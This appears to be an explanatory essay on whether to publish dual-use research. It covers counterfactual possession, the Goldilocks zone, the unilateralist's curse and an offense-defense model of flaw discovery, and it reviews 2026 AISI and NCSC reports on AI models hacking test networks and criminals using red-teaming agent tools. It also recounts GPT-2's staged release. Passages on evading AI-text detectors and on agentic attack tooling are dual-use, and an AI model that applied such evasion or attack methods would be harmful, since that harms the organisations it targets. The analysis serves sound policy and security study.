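A paper adds little to the danger if attackers would have obtained the knowledge without it, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe called counterfactual possession. An attacker might make the discovery independently or hear about it from another attacker. How readily attackers share with one another matters a good deal because one discovery can reach many of them. Other researchers might also publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe refused to count that possibility, for reasons given later in this section.

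To use a finding, attackers must also come across it and understand it, which depends partly on how the researcher writes it up. They may then need money, equipment and skills that no paper can supply. A publication's contribution can range from everything the attack requires to a small part of a large project. A chemist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo reportedly worked out how to make a nerve agent only after finding a missing formula in a chemistry magazine. He could use the formula because he already had the training and the laboratory.

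Even purely defensive work may help an attacker, since the design of a detection system shows what to avoid. Shevlane and Dafoe called this transferability, and it also occurs when knowledge of an attack helps someone build a defence.

Whether publishing a finding helps defenders more than attackers can depend on who the likely attackers are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, reasoned that if the only plausible attackers are a few sophisticated ones, researchers can widely share a dangerous fact that is easy to discover, because those attackers already know it or soon will. If there are many unskilled attackers, discovering that same fact may be the one obstacle that would have stopped most of them.

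### What defenders gain

Like attackers, defenders gain little from a paper if they already know about the threat or would have reached the insight themselves. A warning about one of a system's many hidden weaknesses is therefore valuable, while defenders don't need to be told about a technology's single obvious misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe then added three factors that apply only to defence:

- **People to work on solutions.** A publication helps more if it brings in additional people or organisations to look for a remedy.
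- **Whether a solution exists.** A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of the basic design. Sometimes defenders can detect an attack, but detection is not always enough to stop or deter it. Some attacks are powerful enough to overwhelm any defence.
- **The cost of spreading it.** The owner of a website can change its code once for every visitor. Replacing door locks or changing people's habits takes action by a great many people, who may not bother.

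Withholding a finding can hinder defenders, as a case from 2013 shows. Researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that this also severely limited the number of groups able to develop a treatment. When other laboratories received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original reports on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made it harder to find out how dangerous the toxin was.

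A researcher who wants the defensive benefit without the danger may try to share the finding only with defenders, or publish defensive tools and withhold the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe recommended considering such options. Shapiro and Siegel were less hopeful about selective sharing, at least for general information, because someone has to know which experts to approach and what they need. For example, the managers of the American fingerprint programme had never imagined that people would spoil their prints on purpose, so they had no reason to send data to the experts who could have warned them.

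The more harm an attack could do, the more damage publication does if it leads to an attack, and the more good it does if it leads to a repair. Both effects are larger for a flaw in Facebook than for the same flaw in a small website.

### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it. Less capable attackers cannot use the finding even when it is public, and the most capable could discover it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe called the range in between the Goldilocks zone. They pictured it as the gap between two curves that both rise with an attacker's capability. One curve shows the chance of being able to apply the finding once it is public, and the other shows the chance of discovering it independently.

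They described two extreme cases. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so the zone reaches almost to the top of the skill range. In the "script kiddie" case, named after hackers who run programs they could not write, the finding is ready to use, so the zone reaches down to people with almost no skill.

Publishing a paper's insight, code or weights helps different groups of attackers. The insight mainly helps highly skilled attackers, while the code helps less skilled ones. Who benefits from the weights depends on money as well as skill. If training the model costs a few hundred dollars, withholding the weights stops hardly anyone who has the code and data. If it costs tens of millions, withholding them stops nearly everyone except a few rich companies and governments.

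These zones can also grow after publication. Other people often build on a paper and make its methods easier to use, so an insight that only experts could apply at first may later reach novices as a simple program.

### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows how the factors combine. Suppose a finding would interest 1,105 potential attackers. The fractions below are averages, so 0.3 of a novice means a 30% chance that one novice in the whole group succeeds.

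| Attackers | Number | Capable without publication | Capable with publication | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.3 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Mid-level | 100 | 4 | 40 | 36 |
| Experts | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| **Total** | **1,105** | **8.3** | **54.75** | **46.45** |

The mid-level group accounts for more than three quarters of the increase, although novices outnumber it ten to one. Publication helps this group most because its members have neither too little skill nor too much.

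Now suppose that every capable attacker attacks once, that all attacks do equal harm, and that nobody has a defence unless the finding comes out. Publication prompts a defence that stops a share *d* of the attacks. It reduces the harm only if

*54.75 × (1 − d) < 8.3*, so *d > 1 − 8.3/54.75 ≈ 0.85*

The defence has to stop about 85% of attacks to offset the extra attackers that publication creates. A software patch that works 95% of the time and reaches 95% of users stops about 90%. That leaves 5.3 successful attacks, compared with 8.3 without publication, so publication helps the defenders. A social remedy, such as asking people to check who is calling them, might work 50% of the time and reach 40% of people. It would stop only 20% of attacks, leaving about 44 successful ones.

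The threshold depends on the other factors. If 40 attackers would have been capable anyway, the defence needs to stop only 27% of attacks. But if defenders would have stopped half of the original 8.3 attacks without the paper, the defence must stop more than 92%, a threshold that even the patch doesn't meet. The case for publishing a finding that attackers already know therefore also depends on whether defenders know it.

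The researcher can also compare several forms of release, as Shevlane and Dafoe advised. Suppose the paper without the code enables only 1 novice and 25 mid-level attackers, plus the same 4.75 experts. The threshold then falls from 85% to 73%, although defenders may find it harder to reach even 73% without the code.

### Five fields compared

Shevlane and Dafoe used the framework to explain why publication habits differ so much between fields. Their comparison depends mostly on whether a cheap and effective defence exists.

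| Published finding | What defenders can do with it | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Write a patch, often within weeks, that removes the flaw and spreads through automatic updates | Favours defenders, once the maker has had time to prepare |
| How to make a dangerous pathogen | Develop a vaccine or treatment, if one is possible; HIV still had no vaccine | Often favours attackers; better if a treatment can follow soon |
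| How to copy a building's master key | Give up master keys, which are useful, and change locks by hand | Favours attackers |
| How to attack a site with drones | Very little at the time, because a drone can approach many points by many routes | Favours attackers |
| How to enrich uranium | Almost nothing, since no adequate defence against a nuclear bomb exists | Strongly favours attackers |

Software also differs from the other fields because attackers have a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, even if nobody publishes it. People constantly find new flaws, and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery.

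Even for software, how the researcher discloses the flaw matters. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that were fully disclosed with attacks on those disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the targets, and the first attack was likely to come sooner. Defenders may still gain more than they lose over the life of a flaw, but the benefit depends on the patch arriving in time, which is why it helps to tell the maker first.

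The pathogen row covers very different cases. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that it killed even vaccinated mice. Publication raised the fear that someone could do the same to smallpox, a related virus. Some experts still thought publication was useful because it showed that vaccines alone might not be enough, and it prompted work on drugs. Lewis and colleagues wanted a stronger justification for disclosing the mousepox result than the botulinum sequence. The worst outcome for botulinum was a new weapon of terror, while a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation. The mousepox result was also a larger part of what an attacker would need.

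Researchers can sometimes warn about a danger without creating it. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* offers advice for people who find a gap in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. It recommends taking as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard, because demonstrating that an attack works can be more dangerous than theorizing that it might.

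In 2003, the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Publishing a flaw was normal in computer security, his own field, but locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The framework supports the locksmiths more than one might expect, because nobody can send an update to a metal lock. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that each field's favourite phrases carry hidden assumptions of this kind, such as whether users can fix a flaw once they know about it. "Let users decide for themselves" sounds much less empowering when users have no good options than when they have a patch to install.

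Uranium enrichment is the clearest case for secrecy. A country that receives a centrifuge design can use it to build a bomb, but the design does not help anyone build a better shelter. The main complication is deterrence, which Shevlane and Dafoe mention in a note. If both India and Pakistan have the bomb, each has a reason not to use it first. A framework based only on how well a defence blocks an attack does not obviously account for defenders who prevent attacks by threatening to retaliate.

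### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend a risky paper by saying that another group was about to publish the same result. If that is true, withholding the paper protects nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to ignore this argument and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Suppose ten groups reach the same dangerous result. Each expects one of the others to publish, so each decides that its own paper will make no difference, and all ten publish. Each group was right about its own paper, but together the groups have given attackers a result that they could have jointly withheld. Independent discovery by attackers is different because publication norms won't stop criminals from looking for the result themselves.

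Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the excuse that a paper adds only a little to what is already in print. Many small additions can together produce a dangerous capability even though no single paper looks responsible. Research on generating images, for example, later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. They therefore recommended judging the whole family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to.

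The most disputable step in the framework is judging a publication decision as if the whole field would follow it, because a researcher controls only one paper. A rule that works well when everyone follows it can be a poor guide for someone who follows it alone. Suppose a rival is certain to publish the same finding in a month and cannot be persuaded to wait. Holding back then delays attackers by a month at most, and it delays defenders too. The careful researcher also loses the credit, and the version everyone reads may come from a group that has prepared no defensive tools.

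Shevlane later drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community for his doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. He concluded that staged release depends on coordination and that existing scientific institutions are a weak basis for new rules about sharing. AI researchers build careers on published papers, the field expects them to release their code, and no central authority can make them wait.

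It is hard to justify ignoring what is already in print when deciding whether to publish, since no decision can withdraw it. Lewis and colleagues considered information high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. They compared a dangerous project to a puzzle and thought that the piece hardest to discover deserves the most protection. On this view, a paper that repeats known facts is fairly harmless, but even a short paper can be dangerous if it supplies the last difficult piece.

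Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear who is deciding. A journal or conference makes a rule for many authors at once, so it makes sense for it to consider the effects of publication across the whole field. For a single author, the answer depends on whether other groups would follow the same norm. If they would, the fact that they are likely to publish is a poor excuse for publishing, because they may be using the same excuse. If they would not, it seems as unreasonable to ignore their likely publication as to ignore the chance that attackers will discover the finding themselves.

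People can easily misjudge what others will do. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, but decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project.

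### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described how a dangerous finding can get published even when everyone who holds it means well. Suppose several groups have the same finding, and publishing it would do more harm than good. None of them knows this for certain, so each makes its own estimate, and some will be too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Only one group has to publish, and the others cannot undo it, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is badly wrong.

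The same problem arises in auctions. Even if bidders are right on average about what a painting is worth, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and pays too much. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Bostrom and colleagues named their version the unilateralist's curse.

In their model, the true value of publishing is *V\**, which is negative if publication is harmful. Each of *N* groups sees *V\** plus a random error and publishes if the total is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors (the probability that an error is no larger than a given amount), then one group wrongly publishes a harmful finding with probability

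*p = 1 − F(−V\*)*

and at least one of the *N* groups does so with probability

*P = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

Suppose a finding has a value of −1, and groups that are not selfish, reckless or biased estimate that value with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. A single group wrongly publishes the finding 16% of the time. The chance that at least one group publishes it rises to about 50% with four groups and 82% with ten.

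The unilateralist's curse helps explain why "someone else will publish it" is so often true. It also undermines that argument for publishing first, because the group most eager to publish is likely to be the one that has underestimated the harm. A group that learns others have held back the same result for a year should treat that as evidence that it may have underestimated the harm.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. The groups could compare their reasoning, though if the finding is dangerous, this may spread the information they are worried about. They could decide by majority vote, or each could publish only if it believed that a majority would agree. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, since height is unrelated to optimism. The slogan for this kind of deference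 is "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that a researcher can go on believing that the paper is safe and still not release it.

Groups that cannot communicate can require a higher estimated value before they publish. If findings are as likely to be good as bad, with values spread around zero by about as much as the errors, the best policy for four groups is to publish only when their estimate is above 1. By the model's formula, the chance that somebody releases a finding worth −1 then drops from about 50% to 9%. A finding worth +1 still comes out 94% of the time, because any one of the four can release it. In this simple setting, a lot of extra caution does little harm. It would do more harm if the groups all made the same mistakes, since they might then all withhold a good finding.

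Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues conceded that following their principle of conformity, which favors deferring to the group over acting alone, might not have made the world better throughout history. But they suspected that people remember lone actions that turned out well more than those that failed. They also suggested that scholars used to be far too deferential, so the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Scientists are now rewarded for being original and first, and may no longer need that push.

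*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further, because loyalty, fear of punishment, loss of funding and the difficulty of thinking of anything better already hold people back. It argues that opponents of an action should point to specific harms. It accepts that some areas, such as sharing weapons technology, call for particular caution, but argues that people in those areas already understand the dangers. One commenter replied that the unilateralist's curse model applies only to people who share the same idea of the common good, and that Ellsberg and his colleagues may not have shared one.

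In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the theory and asked where it matters in practice. Society often has later checks that make an early mistake harmless. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing even if a computer model predicts side effects, because years of trials exist to catch them. Armstrong thought the curse deserves most attention where such checks are missing: when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, when regulation is weak, and when the technology is new. Virologists who made flu viruses more transmissible had relied on a system designed for ordinary research, with internal reviews and reviewers who shared most of their priorities. Armstrong put future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three categories.

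## Is AI research riskier to publish than software flaws?

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research was probably riskier to publish than software flaws. They applied their framework to AI in 2020 and tentatively argued that publication would have negative security value "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. A publication has negative security value if it helps misuse more than it helps protection against misuse. They did not claim this of most AI research, and they called their analysis preliminary.

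AI researchers had been borrowing arguments for disclosure from computer security, namely that attackers would work things out anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy didn't work. These are good arguments about software flaws, which programmers can often fix within weeks, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that they applied to AI. The pair argued that AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, and that software for detecting AI activity is a weaker defence than it sounds. The large companies that do much of the defending also tend to have the knowledge already, so a paper teaches them little.

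Most of the evidence from 2026 is about hacking, where Shevlane and Dafoe's critics have the best chance of being right. Shevlane and Dafoe expected digital systems to be the easiest to repair on a large scale, so if spreading AI capabilities helps defenders anywhere, it should help them against hacking. But this evidence is mostly about people who use finished models, and only indirectly about people who read papers.

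### Habits that nobody can patch

In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone and tricked his company into sending them money. The trick worked because people treat a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. Almost everyone has this habit, and it is too useful to give up.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI especially likely to create vulnerabilities that are hard to fix, because it automates tasks that normally take human intelligence. A program that can imitate speech, write like a person or play poker can take a person's place wherever people deal with each other at a distance, such as in phone calls, social media, online banking or gambling. The weakness it exploits may then be an ordinary social practice, which can be much harder to change than a line of code.

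Some researchers replied that the field could warn the public to trust less of what it reads. Shevlane and Dafoe answered that this burdens everyone, and that people who learn to distrust fakes may also stop believing what is true.

Besides warning its staff, a company can tell them to call back on a known number before they act on an urgent request for money, or require two people to approve a large transfer. Neither rule depends on spotting the fake, so a better imitation does not defeat it. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that some technical, institutional or behavioural remedy would work in many cases, and claimed only that such remedies are, on average, harder to put in place than a software patch. The call-back rule is harder to extend to families, because nobody can order a grandmother to follow it when she hears what sounds like her grandson asking for bail money.

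Their paper supports this reason with general argument and a single theft. The theft shows that the trick can work, but not how often it does or how much money people lose to it. A proper test would separate losses to cloned voices from losses to ordinary impostors, and measure how many thefts a call-back rule prevents. Even very large losses would not prove that publishing research was to blame, because a criminal can use a commercial voice service without reading any research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was still exploring the problem in February 2026, when it announced a partnership on voice security with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic speech.

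### Detecting AI activity

A model that can carry out an attack can sometimes recognise the same attack by others. This defensive reason for publishing the model was a common answer to worries about misuse, but Shevlane and Dafoe saw two difficulties with it.

Attackers can train their systems against a detector. The paper on Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles that got past Grover's detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many new examples. Anyone with a copy of a detector can use it to filter out the articles it catches, which is a reason not to give detectors away freely.

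The other difficulty is that a detector that works in the laboratory may still be impractical. To catch cloned voices on the telephone, somebody would have to monitor private calls, pay for a great deal of computing, and deal with false alarms. The false alarms alone could make the detector impractical. If ten calls in a million are fake, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine calls would flag nine or ten fakes and about 10,000 genuine calls, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be right. A bank could tolerate that if it screened only the few calls that ask for a large transfer, but a telephone company could hardly do so if it screened everyone's calls.

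Hacking is a more encouraging example. In 2026, criminals and state-backed groups began using programs that let AI models carry out much of an attack by themselves. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on protecting their computers, found these programs noisy and therefore easy to detect. But the agency warned that they might become harder to detect if their developers start to care about stealth, which would raise the evasion problem again.

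### What each side would know anyway

Withholding a paper does not stop a hostile government that can do the research itself. People made this point about text generators and state disinformation. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that some states may employ researchers who are good enough to do this, but thought it a mistake to consider only the most capable attackers when many others have less talent and computing power. The effect of withholding a paper also depends on what it contains. A range of groups could rebuild a model from a published description, but very few outside AI research could have had the original idea.

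They also asked whether defenders would reach an insight independently. Facebook employed many AI researchers and spent heavily on technical ways to prevent misuse of its platform, so it was more likely than almost any attacker to do so. Facebook would then learn little from a paper, while a moderately skilled attacker could learn a lot.

This reason and the one about social habits will seldom both apply at full strength. A company like Facebook that controls the system under attack may already have the knowledge, but it can also spread a remedy more easily, by changing the system for all its users at once. If the remedy requires millions of people to change what they do, there is no single well-informed defender, and many of those people could learn something from a publication. Both reasons can still apply to one case, as when a platform knows all about fake accounts but can't remove them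 without shutting out real users.

AISI has measured how far freely available (open-weight) models trail closed ones at hacking. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight models would match the more recent jumps made by two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

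So an attacker who cannot use the best model may be able to download something similar within months. This differs from counterfactual possession because the attacker relies on weights another developer has released, rather than discovering anything. Shevlane and Dafoe told researchers to ignore other people's publications when deciding whether to publish. A developer that withholds a hacking capability on its own will probably delay attackers by some months. Several developers acting together might delay them for longer.

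### What happens when both sides search harder

Better AI tools help both attackers and defenders look for the same software flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows why more searching by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

A "zero day" is a flaw that the makers and users of a program do not know about. Suppose a defender's systems contain *N* flaws, and that the attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*. The attacker gains a zero day whenever it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. The expected number of zero days is

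*E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N*

or the number of flaws the attacker finds, multiplied by the share the defender has missed. The minimums are there because nobody can find more than *N* flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that programmers introduce no new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until there is nothing left to find.

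Now let both sides make the same effort, so that each finds a share *p* of the flaws. The formula becomes *Np(1 − p)*, which is largest when each side finds half. Many attackers need only one way in, so it also helps to know the chance that the attacker has at least one zero day. If each side finds each of ten flaws independently with probability *p*, that chance is

*1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^10*

| Share of flaws each side finds (*p*) | Expected zero days, out of ten flaws | Chance of at least one |
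|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

When both sides find very little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it discovers. As they search harder, the attacker collects more zero days for a while, but eventually the defender finds almost all the flaws, leaving hardly any for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe called this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive.

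Their measure of the offense-defense balance, in which a higher number means an easier attack, has the same shape. To expect one zero day, the attacker must find *N/(N − D)* flaws, so the balance is *D(N − D)/N*. If there are ten flaws and the defender finds five, the attacker needs to find only two, and the balance is 2.5. If the defender finds nine, the attacker has to find all ten, and the balance falls to 0.9.

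The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that when defenders find a flaw, attackers have probably not found it, so fixing it does little to weaken them. If so, more searching by both sides would strongly favour attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result while *p* is low, but a different one once defenders find a large share of the flaws. The most sophisticated study Garfinkel and Dafoe knew of on how often people rediscover the same flaw supported Rescorla's premise, though not conclusively.

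A large program is likely to have far more than ten flaws. If it has a thousand and each side finds 99% of them, the attacker can still expect about ten zero days and is almost certain to have at least one. That chance falls to about 10% only when each side finds 99.99%. If attackers need only one way in, defenders of big systems may have to search for a very long time before they see much benefit.

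Two other things could bring the benefit forward. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may find the same flaws. With ten flaws and *p* at 50%, a correlation of 0.8 between their discoveries would cut the expected number of zero days from 2.5 to 0.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might well have this effect, so they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. Defenders could also get the better tools first. If they find half of the ten flaws while attackers find 10%, attackers can expect 0.5 zero days, compared with 4.5 if the shares are reversed.

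In some conflicts, the defender may never gain an advantage when both sides put in more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires missiles to intercept incoming ones. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and interceptors get in each other's way if the ship fires too many at once. If both sides fire ten times as many missiles, about ten times as many get through.

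They left deception, such as fraudulent emails, for later work. Cloned voices seem closer to the missiles than to the software flaws, which supports Shevlane and Dafoe's point about social habits. Fixing a flaw protects everyone who installs the patch, but an employee who sees through one fake call doesn't protect the next person who gets one. If employees stop 99% of fake calls, ten times as many calls will still lead to ten times as many thefts. A call-back rule that everyone in a company follows would change this, because it covers all the calls at once.

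### AI-assisted hacking in late 2026

AI models became much better at hacking during 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI simulation called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI, it completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gave the median cost as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took about 15 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 43 hours. NCSC's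 *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of such models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The machines ran security software, but no person or AI was there to respond to an attack. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network was small and had no real users or cloud services. But AISI thought a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

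A test by the security company Irregular is closer to the search that Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled, because models must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

AI cyber capabilities had already surprised AISI by how fast they were improving. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete by itself, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then beat that trend too.

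Defenders were also finding flaws faster. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the volunteers and companies who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in October alone.

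Nobody can calculate *p* from these figures, because nobody knows how many flaws are left. Programmers have examined the Linux kernel closely for decades, yet they still fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month, so they had probably been far from finding nearly all of them, even if many were minor. Irregular's results suggest that attackers with the best models would also find many flaws and miss many others. The best guess is that both sides are still in the first half of the curve, where better tools for everyone help attackers more. This effect may be weaker if both sides use the same tools, since they would then find many of the same flaws.

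However, attackers in autumn 2026 had little need for zero days. In November the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. AI let attackers work faster, search more thoroughly and spend less. They could now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

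Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does not cover these attacks because it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, many organisations leave known weaknesses unfixed for years. The problem is spreading the solution, which Shevlane and Dafoe thought was easy for software.

The NCSC's account also includes an unusually direct example of attackers using defensive work. The programs behind the rise let an AI model plan and carry out the steps of an attack. Their makers designed them for "red teaming", in which a friendly team attacks an organisation's systems to find weak points. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with access to closed models from illegal resellers. One such program was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

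Fixing flaws quickly has its own dangers. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the National Security Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration, which had to ground aircraft for hours. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The US government saw no sign that the outages were connected or caused by criminals. But companies were rushing to patch flaws that AI had found, which can introduce new faults. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching, while Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. These cases show that hurried repairs can do harm, but they are too few and too varied to support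 an estimate of how much.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had explained in September why this problem affects defenders more. An attacker's program gets a clear signal of success, because it either gets in or it doesn't, and AI systems work well with such signals. Defence often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon remarked that company directors might see little difference between an attack and a botched repair. A human therefore has to weigh each defensive step and answer for it. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported Chismon's conclusion that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

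All this weakens Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast between software and social life. They were right that a social habit is harder to change than a line of code, but installing a patch in a large organisation can also disrupt people's work, and somebody has to take responsibility for it. AI misuse may still be harder to defend against than an ordinary software flaw, but by less than they supposed, because software has proved harder to defend than they assumed.

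### The case for wide access

Someone who favours giving everyone access to capable models can accept most of this and still expect defenders to win. A defender can openly examine and repair its own code and systems, while an attacker has to work from outside and avoid notice. Each repair can protect many users. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that if defenders could ever find a large majority of their flaws, and do it faster than programmers introduced new ones, defence would have a decisive advantage. If progress leads to that point, restricting the tools may only prolong the dangerous period before it.

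Restrictions also affect honest people more than criminals. The attackers the NCSC described were willing to buy access from illegal resellers, which a hospital or a town council would not do. A rule that keeps the best models from the public could leave these organisations unable to check their own systems with tools that some of their attackers already have.

The best evidence for this view is that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after June 2026, when the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months. As late as 3 November, experts had seen no matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. The NCSC reported a rise in attacks three weeks later, but this does not necessarily contradict the experts, since those attackers relied on familiar weaknesses rather than newly discovered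 flaws. Defenders may have been ahead on the flaws that AI had helped to uncover.

But most of these repairs came from large software makers and well-organised projects, the defenders best able to use a new tool. The patches show that giving capable models to these defenders helps, but not whether it also helps to give the models to everyone else, because the same months might have gone better still if only the software makers had had them. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, that arrangement is better while it lasts, because it raises the defenders' share of discoveries without changing the attackers' share. It may not last long, since open-weight models are only months behind.

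Chismon expected AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. The NCSC was building a system called Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and essential services, but he acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to make such systems safe enough to act alone. Until then, the value of wide access probably depends on how many organisations have people who can act on what a model finds. A small hospital might use a cheap model to list its forgotten accounts and unpatched machines in an afternoon. The list would help the hospital if a technician had the time and authority to deal with these problems, but an attacker with the same model could produce the same list and exploit whatever was left unfixed.

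## What happened when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps over nine months of 2019. It looked for misuse between the steps, found no strong evidence of any, and then released the full model. The work produced useful measurements of how readers and detection software respond to machine-written text. It could not show whether the delay prevented any harm, because nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February.

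### The model and the feared misuses

Given the opening of a text, GPT-2 assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI trained four versions on a large collection of mostly English web pages. The smallest had 124 million weights, usually called parameters, and the largest had about 1.5 billion.

Clark (2024), who helped run the release as OpenAI's policy director, looked back on it in *Import AI 375*. The full model had set new records on seven of eight standard language tests without being tuned for any of them. Performance also rose steadily with size, so Clark and his colleagues were already thinking about the successors anyone could build by making the model bigger.

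In February 2019 OpenAI listed the misuses it could imagine for models like GPT-2: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People were already doing all of these things by hand, and the worry was that a machine would make them much cheaper.

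### The four releases

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) gives OpenAI's own account of the staged release. OpenAI planned to study the smaller models first and use the findings to decide about releasing the larger ones. The delay would also give researchers time to work on defences and the public time to become a little more sceptical of what it read.

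| Month (2019) | Model released | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | A research paper and an announcement of the risks |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four models, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
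| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A stronger detector and an updated report |

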